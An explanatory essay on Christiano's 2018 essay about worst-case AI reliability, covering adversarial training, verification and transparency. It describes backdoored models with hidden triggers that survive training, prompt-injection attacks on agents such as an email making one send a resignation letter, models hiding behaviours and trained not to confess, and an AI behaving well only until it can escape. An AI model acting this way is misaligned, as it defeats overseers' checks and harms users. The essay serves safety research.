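# Paul Christiano's "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" and the idea of relaxed adversarial training

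## What problem does the essay address?

"Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" is an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, first published on 1 February 2018. It discusses how to train an AI system that never fails catastrophically, even on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Christiano considers three families of techniques: searching for failures and training them away, proving that none exist, and looking inside the model. He thinks all three are very difficult but sees no decisive reason to give up on any of them. Later work on the same problem led to relaxed adversarial training, a proposal in which the adversary searching for failures can describe a dangerous situation without having to construct it.

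In 2017 Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. He then took up alignment research at the AI company OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) introduction on the podcast AXRP. Christiano calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. NIST, the US standards agency, credits him with pioneering work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their outputs. He did not work on any of the essay's three techniques in 2018. He wanted to explain why he still had hope, and he told readers to take the essay as the view of an outsider with no novel proposals.

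The copy on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, is dated 28 January 2019, though until the day before, the page had shown a date in November 2018. It appears under the heading "Possible approaches" in *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a series of posts that Christiano compiled to present one approach to alignment. The repost uses the older text, although Christiano had written an updated version, "Worst-case guarantees", eight days earlier.

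### Average and worst-case performance

Machine learning trains a model to score well on average over a large set of examples. Formally, training raises the average of f(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from a distribution D, where M(x) is the model's output and f scores that output. Worst-case performance is the model's lowest score on any possible input. A model can have an excellent average score and still fail disastrously on some inputs, because rare failures barely change the average.

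Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails disastrously on one input in ten million. A test on a million random inputs has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. If people then use the model a hundred million times, they should expect ten disasters. This is the favorable case, in which the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If the distribution changes, a good average in training doesn't guarantee even good average performance in use.

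When a model does badly on new data, engineers can usually notice the failure and retrain it. Christiano thinks this routine works well and limits the total damage over time, as long as somebody is still able to retrain the model. He worries about a model that, under some new condition, starts dismantling the process for correcting it, because one such error is enough to make retraining impossible. In his interview with Filan, he described a future in which AI systems do nearly all important cognitive work and, by default, run most of the militaries that matter. People who discover late that those systems' goals conflict with their own may no longer be able to hand the work to anyone else.

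Christiano called this difficulty one of the most likely reasons why "prosaic" alignment, meaning the alignment of systems built with roughly today's machine learning, might turn out to be impossible, though he added that the empirical facts would also have to be unlucky. The Alignment Research Center, which he later founded, still starts from the same problem. The running example in its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is an AI engineering assistant that is useful and generally safe, but must never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. If the inputs that trigger such a suggestion are rare enough, even billions of samples may not include one.

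### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano had already formalized the problem in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, reposted in 2019). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Traditional machine learning cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. Christiano needs only much weaker assumptions because he gives the learner an oracle that can recognize a catastrophe from a description.

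An agent acts in an environment over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle, who might be a quality-assurance analyst, can look at any transcript and say whether it is catastrophic. Transcripts can be invented, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Once the agent is acting for real, it can no longer consult the oracle, because nobody has time to review each proposed action. A single real catastrophe counts as immediate failure.

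A transcript is "catastrophic" only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Christiano also assumes that some policies, or rules for choosing actions, never lead to a catastrophic transcript whatever the environment does. Reinforcement learning usually aims to earn as much reward as the best policy in some class, but here the learner only has to do as well as the best of the policies in that class that never make a catastrophic decision. Christiano measures its success by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward provided that none occurs.

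This is easy with unlimited calls to the oracle. Before each episode, we run the agent in every possible environment. If a run ends in catastrophe, we add its transcript to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. With a competent learner, the process provably ends, because the number of corrections is at most the time it takes to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. But running the agent in every possible environment requires an exponentially large search.

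Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. Before each real episode the two go through a loop:

1. The agent and the adversary take turns, the agent choosing actions and the adversary choosing what the agent observes, until they have produced a transcript.
2. If the oracle finds the transcript catastrophic, the adversary wins. The transcript enters the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count of games returns to zero.
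3. If the transcript is harmless, it enters the adversary's training data with a reward of −1, and another game begins.
4. Once the adversary has failed through a full run of N games, the agent moves on to the real episode.

The method relies on the assumption that if a well-trained adversary cannot provoke a catastrophe, the real environment cannot either. Christiano did not think the method could work on its own, but he expected it to combine well with other techniques.

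Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the assumption about safe policies is stronger than it looks. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for every terrible outcome there is some environment that produces it no matter what the agent does, so no policy is safe. To avoid this, either something has to limit the environment or the oracle has to judge the agent's decisions. Another commenter replied that Christiano's two conditions already require a bad decision. Shah accepted that, but thought the post should have stated that the oracle needs to be able to judge decisions, because the guarantee then covers only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. That limit seems acceptable, since an agent told to prevent every conceivable disaster would spend its resources watching for disasters and neglect its job.

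### Benign and malign failures

In the 2018 essay, Christiano narrows the problem by distinguishing benign failures from malign ones. A failure is benign when a system performs poorly because it cannot handle a new situation, and malign when the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. If someone asks the engineering assistant for a bridge on a type of soil it never met in training and it produces a bad design, the failure is benign, however many people the bridge might kill. The failure would be malign in the case the Alignment Research Center describes, where the assistant deliberately avoids suggesting a doomsday device during training and looks for a chance to suggest one when the harm would be real.

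Christiano is mostly interested in malign failures, and he says that this narrower focus matters for his optimism. Nobody can train a model to be good at everything it might encounter. Training a model never to choose actions that are well optimized to break its own training process is a far smaller demand, and a great many models might satisfy it. Such a model can stay well away from anything irreversible, and he hopes that this will not make it much worse at its work. Incompetence alone may also seldom produce the worst outcomes. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to stumble into by chance. That argument is weaker where the system already controls something dangerous, such as a weapon, because a simple blunder could then cause a catastrophe.

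Avoiding catastrophe may not separate neatly from the rest of a system's work. If people want an AI system to help with a task as large as preventing nuclear war, all of its reasoning may depend on good judgment about disaster, and many small decisions could go wrong together. Christiano partly concedes the point, since he does not expect to get the policy that is best by human values. He aims only to rule out a class of failures that he regards as failures of alignment.

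He also admits that the line between benign and malign is not always clear. A system might first predict what a person wants and then search all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, that mistake is benign, a gap in knowledge. But the search selects strategies that score well on the prediction, including some that score well only because the prediction is wrong, and a better search finds more of these. A small misunderstanding can thus turn the system into a capable optimizer working against the person's real preferences.

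Christiano's proposed solution is to build corrigible systems, which try to keep humans informed and able to correct or stop them, rather than systems that directly pursue the optimal outcome. A corrigible system with a slightly wrong idea of someone's preferences would still tell that person what it was doing and accept correction, so its errors would tend to stay benign. He hopes that this would distinguish benign from malign failures more sharply, in a way the three techniques could exploit, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

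In the discussion of *Learning with catastrophes*, Shah also suggested that corrigibility alone might be enough if explicit training against catastrophes proved too hard or too expensive, since even a corrigible agent of low capability would know enough to avoid catastrophic behavior in practice. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, replied with a passage from the 2018 essay. He read it as saying that worst-case training is needed to get a truly corrigible agent in the first place. Without it, developers could end up with an agent that looks corrigible on the training distribution and turns malign after deployment. Shah agreed. Wei Dai's argument is stronger, because a model can behave corrigibly on every training example and still fail to do so on other inputs.

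### An overseer smarter than the model

Christiano's techniques depend on an overseer, the person or system that recognizes malign failures by judging whether an output is catastrophically bad. A human may be able to do this for weak systems, but a powerful system could take a catastrophic action that looks inoffensive to a human. Christiano thinks the techniques are much more likely to work if the overseer is significantly smarter than the model being trained. He attributes part of safety researchers' earlier pessimism about reliability to their assumption that models would be much smarter than their overseers.

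Amplification is his plan for getting such an overseer. A person, or a model standing in for one, breaks a hard question into easier ones and passes these to many copies of the current model. Together they can judge work that none of them could judge alone. Developers train a new model with this group as its supervisor, make copies of the new model, and repeat. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* describes the result as a chain in which each aligned AI helps to build a slightly smarter one that is still aligned. Christiano and Amodei, presenting the idea for OpenAI, stressed that it lets humans indirectly supervise tasks they could neither perform nor judge themselves. At each step, the overseer should remain more capable than the single model it supervises.

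The proposal risks circularity because the overseer consists of models that are themselves reliable only on average. It might perform well in general and still miss the flaw in the one model that people are about to deploy. Christiano would therefore devote about half of the overseer's training to searching for malign behavior in the current model. An overseer that kept failing at that search would then have poor average performance, which ordinary training can improve. He concedes that the scheme fails if no learnable model can do the checking.

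With a strong overseer, "never fail catastrophically" can be made a concrete objective, which is to find a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. Christiano thinks a strong overseer could realistically spot a malign failure from the input and output, but he notes that this may first require solving "informed oversight", the problem of giving the overseer enough knowledge of how the model arrived at its output.

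### The problem restated in 2025

In his 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called much the same difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He divides the situations an AI system may face into safe and dangerous inputs, where an input is dangerous if going rogue is a real option that could succeed. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, but they also need good behavior on dangerous ones, which they cannot check without risking that the AI goes rogue.

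Carlsmith does not think this alone makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance, and engineers did get the moon landing right. He also asks for less than Christiano did, since he requires a system to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, rather than on every conceivable one. But he thinks the leap from safe to dangerous inputs is harder for advanced AI, for several reasons. Developers may be unable to tell good behavior from bad even on safe inputs, a job Christiano gives to the overseer, or they may recognize bad behavior and fail to train it away. They lack access to some of the inputs they would like to test. The system may be working against their tests, and they understand little of its internal computation.

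If a system behaves safely the first time it moves from safe inputs to dangerous ones, that is real evidence that the method works, but each new set of dangerous inputs must also go right the first time. As systems become more capable, fewer inputs are safe to test them on. Carlsmith notes that a system skilled enough at hacking might be dangerous to run at all behind most of the cybersecurity now available.

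## Can an adversary find every catastrophic failure?

Adversarial training builds a search for catastrophic failures into the training process. It follows the pattern of the game in Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*, with the overseer in place of the oracle. Developers train the model on each failure the adversary finds. When it finds no more, Christiano writes, "we hope that none exist".

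Machine learning researchers already used adversarial training in 2018, mostly for a narrower purpose. Changes too small for a human to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, so researchers train classifiers on pictures altered this way. Christiano's adversary may use any input, but it only needs to find catastrophic behavior, not ordinary mistakes.

### The cost of the next failure

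Christiano's main objection to the technique is that the adversary has probably missed something, however hard developers test. In his example, the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so the tenth takes about 17 minutes and the twentieth takes 12 days. A year is a little less than 2^25 seconds, so a year of search reaches the 24th failure. A thousand times as much search reaches only the 34th, because a thousand is roughly 2^10.

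Deployment is also a search for failures, though an unintended one. Suppose the developers search for a year and then run a million copies of the model for another year, with each copy meeting new situations as fast as the adversary did. Together the copies would reach the 44th failure, and users would run into about twenty that the developers had never seen. Christiano thinks something like this is inevitable if the adversary has no extra help, because the world is many times more complex than any training procedure.

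The formula is only an illustration, but it shows that slowing the growth in difficulty would help more than speeding up the adversary. Doubling the adversary's speed gains one more failure. If the Nth failure took 2^(N/2) seconds instead, a year of search would reach the 49th. The argument also treats every failure as separate. If training on the first 24 failures also removed most of the rest, the adversary would not have to find them all. Only experiments can show how far that happens.

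Christiano also worries that adversarial training might take a very long time to converge to a model on which the adversary keeps failing. It might also never converge, because training improves a model through small steps and can get stuck where no small step helps. He considers both important research problems but much less likely to be fatal.

### Making the search easier

The essay lists six ways to make the adversary's job easier. One gives the adversary control over part of the model's internal computation, and another allows it a wider set of attacks, borrowed from verification.

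Developers can use interpretability to guide the adversary's search. If part of the engineering assistant's computation tracked whether a human would review its designs, the adversary could concentrate on requests for designs that nobody would review. Anthropic lists faster searches for concerning behavior as one possible use of understanding a model's cognition.

Interpretability can also widen the definition of a failure. The adversary could win by getting the model to reason in a way that looks as if it would lead to catastrophe in another situation, even when the output is harmless. This matters most when the dangerous input is almost impossible to construct. Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, quotes the extreme example of a model that misbehaves only if a cryptographic hash of its input (a number computed from the input in a way that is hard to predict)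 starts with 80 zero bits. An adversary trying random inputs would need about 2^80 attempts, or roughly a trillion trillion, to find one that works. It might discover the condition by inspecting the model, but it still could not produce an input that met the condition. It wouldn't need such an input if the suspicious check itself counted as a failure. The drawback is false alarms, since a model may also reason about a catastrophe to prevent it.

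An adversary that supplies inputs to a system has to make them pass for real. That is hard if the system watches live video from a thousand cameras, because it might detect small flaws in a forgery and misbehave only when it finds none. Christiano suggests distorting or abstracting the system's observations so that they are easier to imitate. A system that received a short written summary of each video would be much easier to fool, but it would also have less information about the world and might do its job worse.

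The last option keeps the adversary's task the same but makes the adversary more capable through amplification, which Christiano also relies on for the overseer. An adversary that can use many copies of a model could divide up the search and combine the results. Adding copies alone would not help much, because by the 2^N formula, a thousand copies searching in parallel find only ten more failures than one copy. The group also needs a better search method than a single copy uses.

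### Knowing when the search is complete

In a comment on the essay, Shah found it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find every way a model might fail, but thought it would be very hard to do this "knowably", with a strong argument that it had missed none. If an adversary finds no failures, an observer can't tell whether the model is safe or the adversary is too weak.

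This seems right as a point about guarantees, and Christiano offers only hope in reply. Developers can still collect evidence about how good their adversary is. Christiano later suggested checking whether testers' methods catch serious problems in artificial cases.

Statistics can also get more out of a test that turned up nothing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. These models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. For each test query the researchers estimate the probability p of the bad behavior, even if it never actually occurred, and convert it into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest queries,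 the share scoring above ψ follows a simple pattern:

log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten riskiest test queries, then extend the line to estimate the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

That improves on counting failures, but the method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. It also needs the risk to rise gradually from one query to the next. The model with the hash trigger would have practically no chance of misbehaving on any test query, so there would be no trend to extrapolate. Shah's objection therefore still applies to malign failures with a sharp and rare trigger.

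### Redwood Research's injury experiment

The safety organization Redwood Research made the first serious attempt to get very high reliability out of adversarial training, in a project Christiano proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) used physical injury in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and the system drew new sentences until one scored low enough. Any injury the classifier let through counted as a catastrophic failure.

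The team set the classifier's threshold as low as it could without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories. It settled on values between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so even a sentence with a score of 0.3 percent was rejected. This filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. Most of the classifier's reliability came from this strict threshold. Before any adversarial training, it missed only 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set of about 100,000 snippets.

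The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote stories by hand, watching how the classifier's score changed. They could submit a story as a successful attack if it contained an injury and scored below 0.05, a looser threshold than the final one.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful attacks, and the team kept the versions that still got past the classifier.
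- Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

After all three rounds, contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13 against the original classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The number of injuries missed in the random test set stayed at 2. The final classifier also resisted attacks that had beaten earlier versions, and most attacks that beat it would have beaten them too. Training seems to have removed some failures without creating many new ones. But under the 2^N formula, removing a single failure would also double the search time, and the classifier is still far from never failing.

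The researchers came to share that view. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the classifier had improved against the kinds of attack used in training, but probably not much against others. The team also said that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one member used the tool to write a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, an example that took around 40 minutes to find. The classifier gave the story a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury. The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks, which would help it flag those attacks without making it more reliable on other text.

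The team did not take this as proof that the technique fails. The classifier was small, the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the team updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the tool. The task was also a poor match for Christiano's main concern, because a classifier that misses an injury has usually misunderstood the story, which is a benign failure. The team concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that a model can cause only through competence, since a capable model can avoid those by not attempting them.

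A 2024 experiment came closer to the malign case. Evan Hubinger, who had developed relaxed adversarial training in 2019, worked with colleagues to plant trojans in language models. Trojans are hidden behaviors that appear only when a particular trigger is present. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these behaviors could survive adversarial training, which in some cases taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely and so hid the problem better. Because the researchers planted the trojans themselves, the experiment helps show whether training can remove such behavior, but not how often it would arise on its own.

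### Results from current AI agents

Companies now use adversarial training on AI agents that read email and browse the web. They mainly want to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's passport number, and an agent that mistakes this for a request from the user may obey.

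Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives unusually direct evidence on failures not seen in training. The researchers built many realistic conversations in which the model used tools such as email. They automatically generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with safe responses, and trained the model on these pairs. They also did further adversarial training through reinforcement learning. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The researchers then ran fresh attacks against the new model, using three automated methods to try to steal a passport number. The figures are the percentage of test cases in which the best attack succeeded.

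| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average. Resistance to random-looking text carried over completely to the calendar tool, which was left out of training, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden emails. But TAP, the strongest attack, still succeeded almost every time on that tool. Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The researchers think its greater capability probably made the improvement against ordinary-language attacks smaller.

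They also tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts that involved five tools absent from the adversarial training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92 percent to 18 percent. Without the fresh attacks, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that the new model was highly robust. An adversary has to search the current model, because its record against the previous one is weak evidence about the failures that remain. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its data, and its experiments combine attacks that a model can resist individually.

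OpenAI runs the loop continuously for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find injections that work. Before committing to an attack, it can try it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions, which outside attackers cannot see. This is close to Christiano's idea of guiding the search by looking at the model's thinking. In one case the attacker planted an email that caused the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. It also found strategies absent from the company's human testing and from outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

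Even so, OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. That goal is sensible for failures a company can repair afterwards. Christiano counts behavior as benign even when it serves an outside attacker, because it does not systematically work against human values.

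## Can proofs or a look inside the model do what search cannot?

Adversarial training can find failures but can't show that none remain. The essay's other two techniques are meant to address this limit. Verification aims to prove that no input in a stated set makes a model violate a stated property. Transparency aims to understand a model's internal computation well enough to predict a failure without finding the input that triggers it.

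### Complexity and specification

Christiano sees two obstacles to verification, complexity and specification. Proving anything about a model complex enough to be useful is extremely hard. He thinks developers may still manage it, because they can train the model to be easy to verify and only have to prove an easy property that the model satisfies with room to spare.

Specification seems a worse problem at first. A proof needs a precise statement of the property to be proved, and nobody can define a catastrophic action mathematically. For the engineering assistant, no formula separates catastrophic designs from harmless ones. Christiano offers three ways around this but considers none sufficient on its own.

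One option is to use the overseer as the specification, so that a model is safe if the overseer would never judge its output catastrophic. But an overseer made of people is a physical process, so a mathematical proof can't refer to it. Developers would have to train a model of the overseer and trust that instead. Christiano argues that this makes the problem a little easier as well as moving it, because the overseer model doesn't have to run once the system is in use and can therefore be much slower than the system. Verification could then turn a very slow reliable model into a fast reliable one.

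Amplification could supply the trusted model in stages. If developers trust a model of one person's judgment, they can trust an overseer built from many copies of it. They can then verify each new model against the overseer that precedes it. The first model has no preceding overseer. Christiano suggests that it could be weak or answer only a narrow range of questions, or that developers could leave humans out and begin from some simple, explicit core of reasoning.

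Shah thought this was possible in theory but would take a lot of computation, because most verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification. Christiano replied that if the specification is somewhat slower than the model, verification should need only somewhat more computation. Shah then explained that he was worried about the number of checks, because he expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more of them than training does. He expected the gap to widen in more complex environments.

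Christiano thought that this depends on the property. Some properties are so easy to satisfy that even a random model has them, or that any model is close to one that does. If useful behavior takes up nearly all of the model's capacity, verifying such a property might add little to the resources needed for training. Shah agreed that the resources needed were therefore not a clear obstacle. "Never help to build a doomsday device" may be easy in this sense, since a model that outputs noise satisfies it. But that model is safe only because it is useless, so a capable model has to satisfy the property in some other way.

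### Trading attacks for proofs

Christiano's remaining suggestion, verification without a formal specification, relies on a relation between attacks and proofs. An adversary looks for one input on which the model behaves badly. The most direct way to prove that no such input exists is to list every possible input and check that the model behaves well on each. That list is exponentially long, and the adversary's search is hard for a related reason.

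A proof can be much shorter if we let the adversary choose from a larger set of attacks, which includes every real attack but also some that no real input could produce. If nothing in the larger set succeeds, then no real attack can succeed either. Enlarging the set this way is called a relaxation, and a good relaxation makes it easy to work out the best that the adversary can do.

Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1:

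f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Up to x = 0.5, the right-hand unit is 0 and f(x) = x. Beyond that point, both units increase at the same rate and f(x) stays at 0.5, so the output never exceeds 0.5.

A simple verifier bounds each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) between 0 and 0.5, so their difference is at most 1 − 0 = 1. The relaxed adversary reaches 1 by treating x as 1 in the left-hand unit and as 0 in the right-hand unit. No real input can do this because both units receive the same x, but the verifier ignores that constraint. If safety requires the output to stay below 1.2, the verifier can certify the network. If the limit is 0.7, the network is just as safe, but the verifier can't prove it. This is why Christiano wants properties that hold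 with slack, which even a crude proof can establish.

Verifiers can recover some of the lost precision by splitting the problem. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and bound the units on each, the highest bound falls to 0.6, which is enough to certify the limit of 0.7. But a network with k inputs would need 10^k pieces. For a small color image with 3,072 input values, that is 10^3072 pieces.

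Christiano proposed applying the same trade to the overseer. Developers would extend the overseer so that it can also judge impossible attacks, then train an adversary to find attacks that it judges catastrophic. They would no longer have to define a catastrophe formally, but they would give up the traditional proof, and Christiano expected only a statistical guarantee in its place. The overseer would also have to answer stranger questions, such as whether, in the ReLU example, a combination of values that no input produces should count as dangerous.

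### What verifiers can prove

In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (March 2019), Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues set out a three-part program at DeepMind: search for violations of a specification, train models to satisfy it, and prove that they do. For training, they passed separate bounds, like those in the ReLU example, through the network layer by layer. These bounds are quick to compute, so training can tighten them directly, much as Christiano had hoped. Their method of proof is "sound but incomplete", meaning that it never certifies a false property but fails to certify some true ones. They also noted that correct behavior is often difficult to state precisely.

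Six years later, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), still called neural network verification an open problem. In this annual contest, tools try to prove properties of given networks or find counterexamples within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reported that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples.

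The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The typical property to prove is that small changes to an image's pixels do not change the classifier's answer. The contest also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but these have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while frontier language models can have trillions. Some problems cover every state a system can be in, as Christiano would want, but they involve controllers with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

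One set of problems involves text, including users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer everywhere in a small box around a sentence and its paraphrases. Such a proof does not cover the language model or any paraphrase that falls outside the box.

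Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list one image classifier that is right 83.5 percent of the time. For 66.0 percent of images, a verifier can prove that it stays right when each color value changes by up to 2/255. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, its ordinary accuracy was 57.2 percent, and the proofs covered 35.5 percent of images.

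Verification tools may improve quickly. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code, and it settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Faster tools help with complexity, but somebody still has to specify what a catastrophe is.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center describes its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. It tries to estimate how often a model would fail, having given up on strict proof. Its *Competing with sampling* starts from a scheme close to Christiano's. A detector C outputs 1 if the output of the model M is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. An adversary adjusts the distribution of inputs x to raise the probability of catastrophe, E[C(M(x))], while developers train M to lower it.

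That probability is hard to measure. If it is 10^−18, random testing needs about 10^18 samples to find a single case. But suppose developers analyze the model and the detector and find that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. They can then estimate each chance separately, using only about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

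Real networks will rarely divide so neatly. The center expects an explanation of a network to be as large as the network and perhaps as incomprehensible to people, so it wants an algorithm to read the explanation. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that with the right explanation such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random testing. In the time it takes to run the model 1/ε² times, it should produce an estimate G with

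(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

where M now includes the detector. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. The full version of the conjecture requires this on average over many related questions, since otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

The center also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimate may never rely on the assumption that a model's behavior on untested inputs resembles its behavior on tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Random testing would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100/2^n, unless something in the network's structure explained the pattern. This approach is very cautious, but it suits a model that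 might behave well only when it detects a test.

So far the method works on simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes algorithms that track the statistics of a network's activations from layer to layer. They beat random sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, and for rare outputs their advantage grows as the probability shrinks. But these networks have random weights. In a trained network, the algorithm must also account for the structure that training has created. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the center does not fully understand even one nontrivial problem of this kind.

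Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself, which for a neural network means training it. He gives the second bet less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving the center's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10 percent.

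### Reading a model's thoughts

In the 2018 essay, transparency means that the overseer understands the model directly. Christiano illustrates its value with an example he admits is weird. Aliens simulate human evolution to produce a mathematician, then take some humans out of the simulation and train them on alien math problems. Over a few generations, the aliens remove everyone who doesn't cooperate. The remaining humans solve every problem faithfully, and behavioral tests suggest that they always will. If the aliens could look inside their heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

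Christiano argues that transparency is more likely to work against malign failures than benign ones, because a malign failure requires intelligence. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes many small changes that improve a model's performance on the training data. If part of a model never does anything on that data, gradient descent has no way to make it intelligent. A model that turns against its developers must therefore use parts that were already active, but harmless, during training. Developers could look for those parts by examining the model as it runs on its training data, without analyzing every conceivable input.

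Shah first took this to assume that AI systems won't generalize well beyond their training data. The essay's wording made that mistake easy, since it stated that a model's behavior "can only be intelligent when it is exercised on the training distribution". Christiano explained that the intelligent parts of a model must have been used during training, because only training makes them intelligent, but that they may work just as well on unfamiliar inputs. Shah found the argument clearer after this explanation.

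The argument is sound for models that gradient descent produced, but finding the machinery may not reveal the danger. The humans in the example use the same skills to solve a math problem and to plan an escape. Aliens who watched their brains during a math problem would see those skills at work, but perhaps no thought of escape. Christiano suggests that a model that would fail under some condition must in some sense be testing for that condition during training. This fits the model with the hash trigger, which has to compute the hash of every input, but it fits less well if a model has a general ability to notice opportunities and a goal that makes some of them attractive. Current language models can also work out new plans as they run, using reasoning skills they learned on harmless tasks. Developers would therefore have to understand the model's goals as well as its active parts.

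Inspecting a finished model may also fail because its weights could be scrambled. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Standard analysis of a model scrambled this way would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to monitor the training process and record the model's structure as it forms.

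Shah expected transparency tools to make models safer but not to guarantee safety, because nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. Christiano agrees that models smarter than people will be harder to understand, and he again relies on amplification to address this.

### Finding planted behavior

Researchers can test these tools by planting a bad behavior in a model and having someone else look for it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams who did not know its objective. Three teams uncovered the objective, using interpretability among other techniques.

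In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of test into a benchmark. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior was right.

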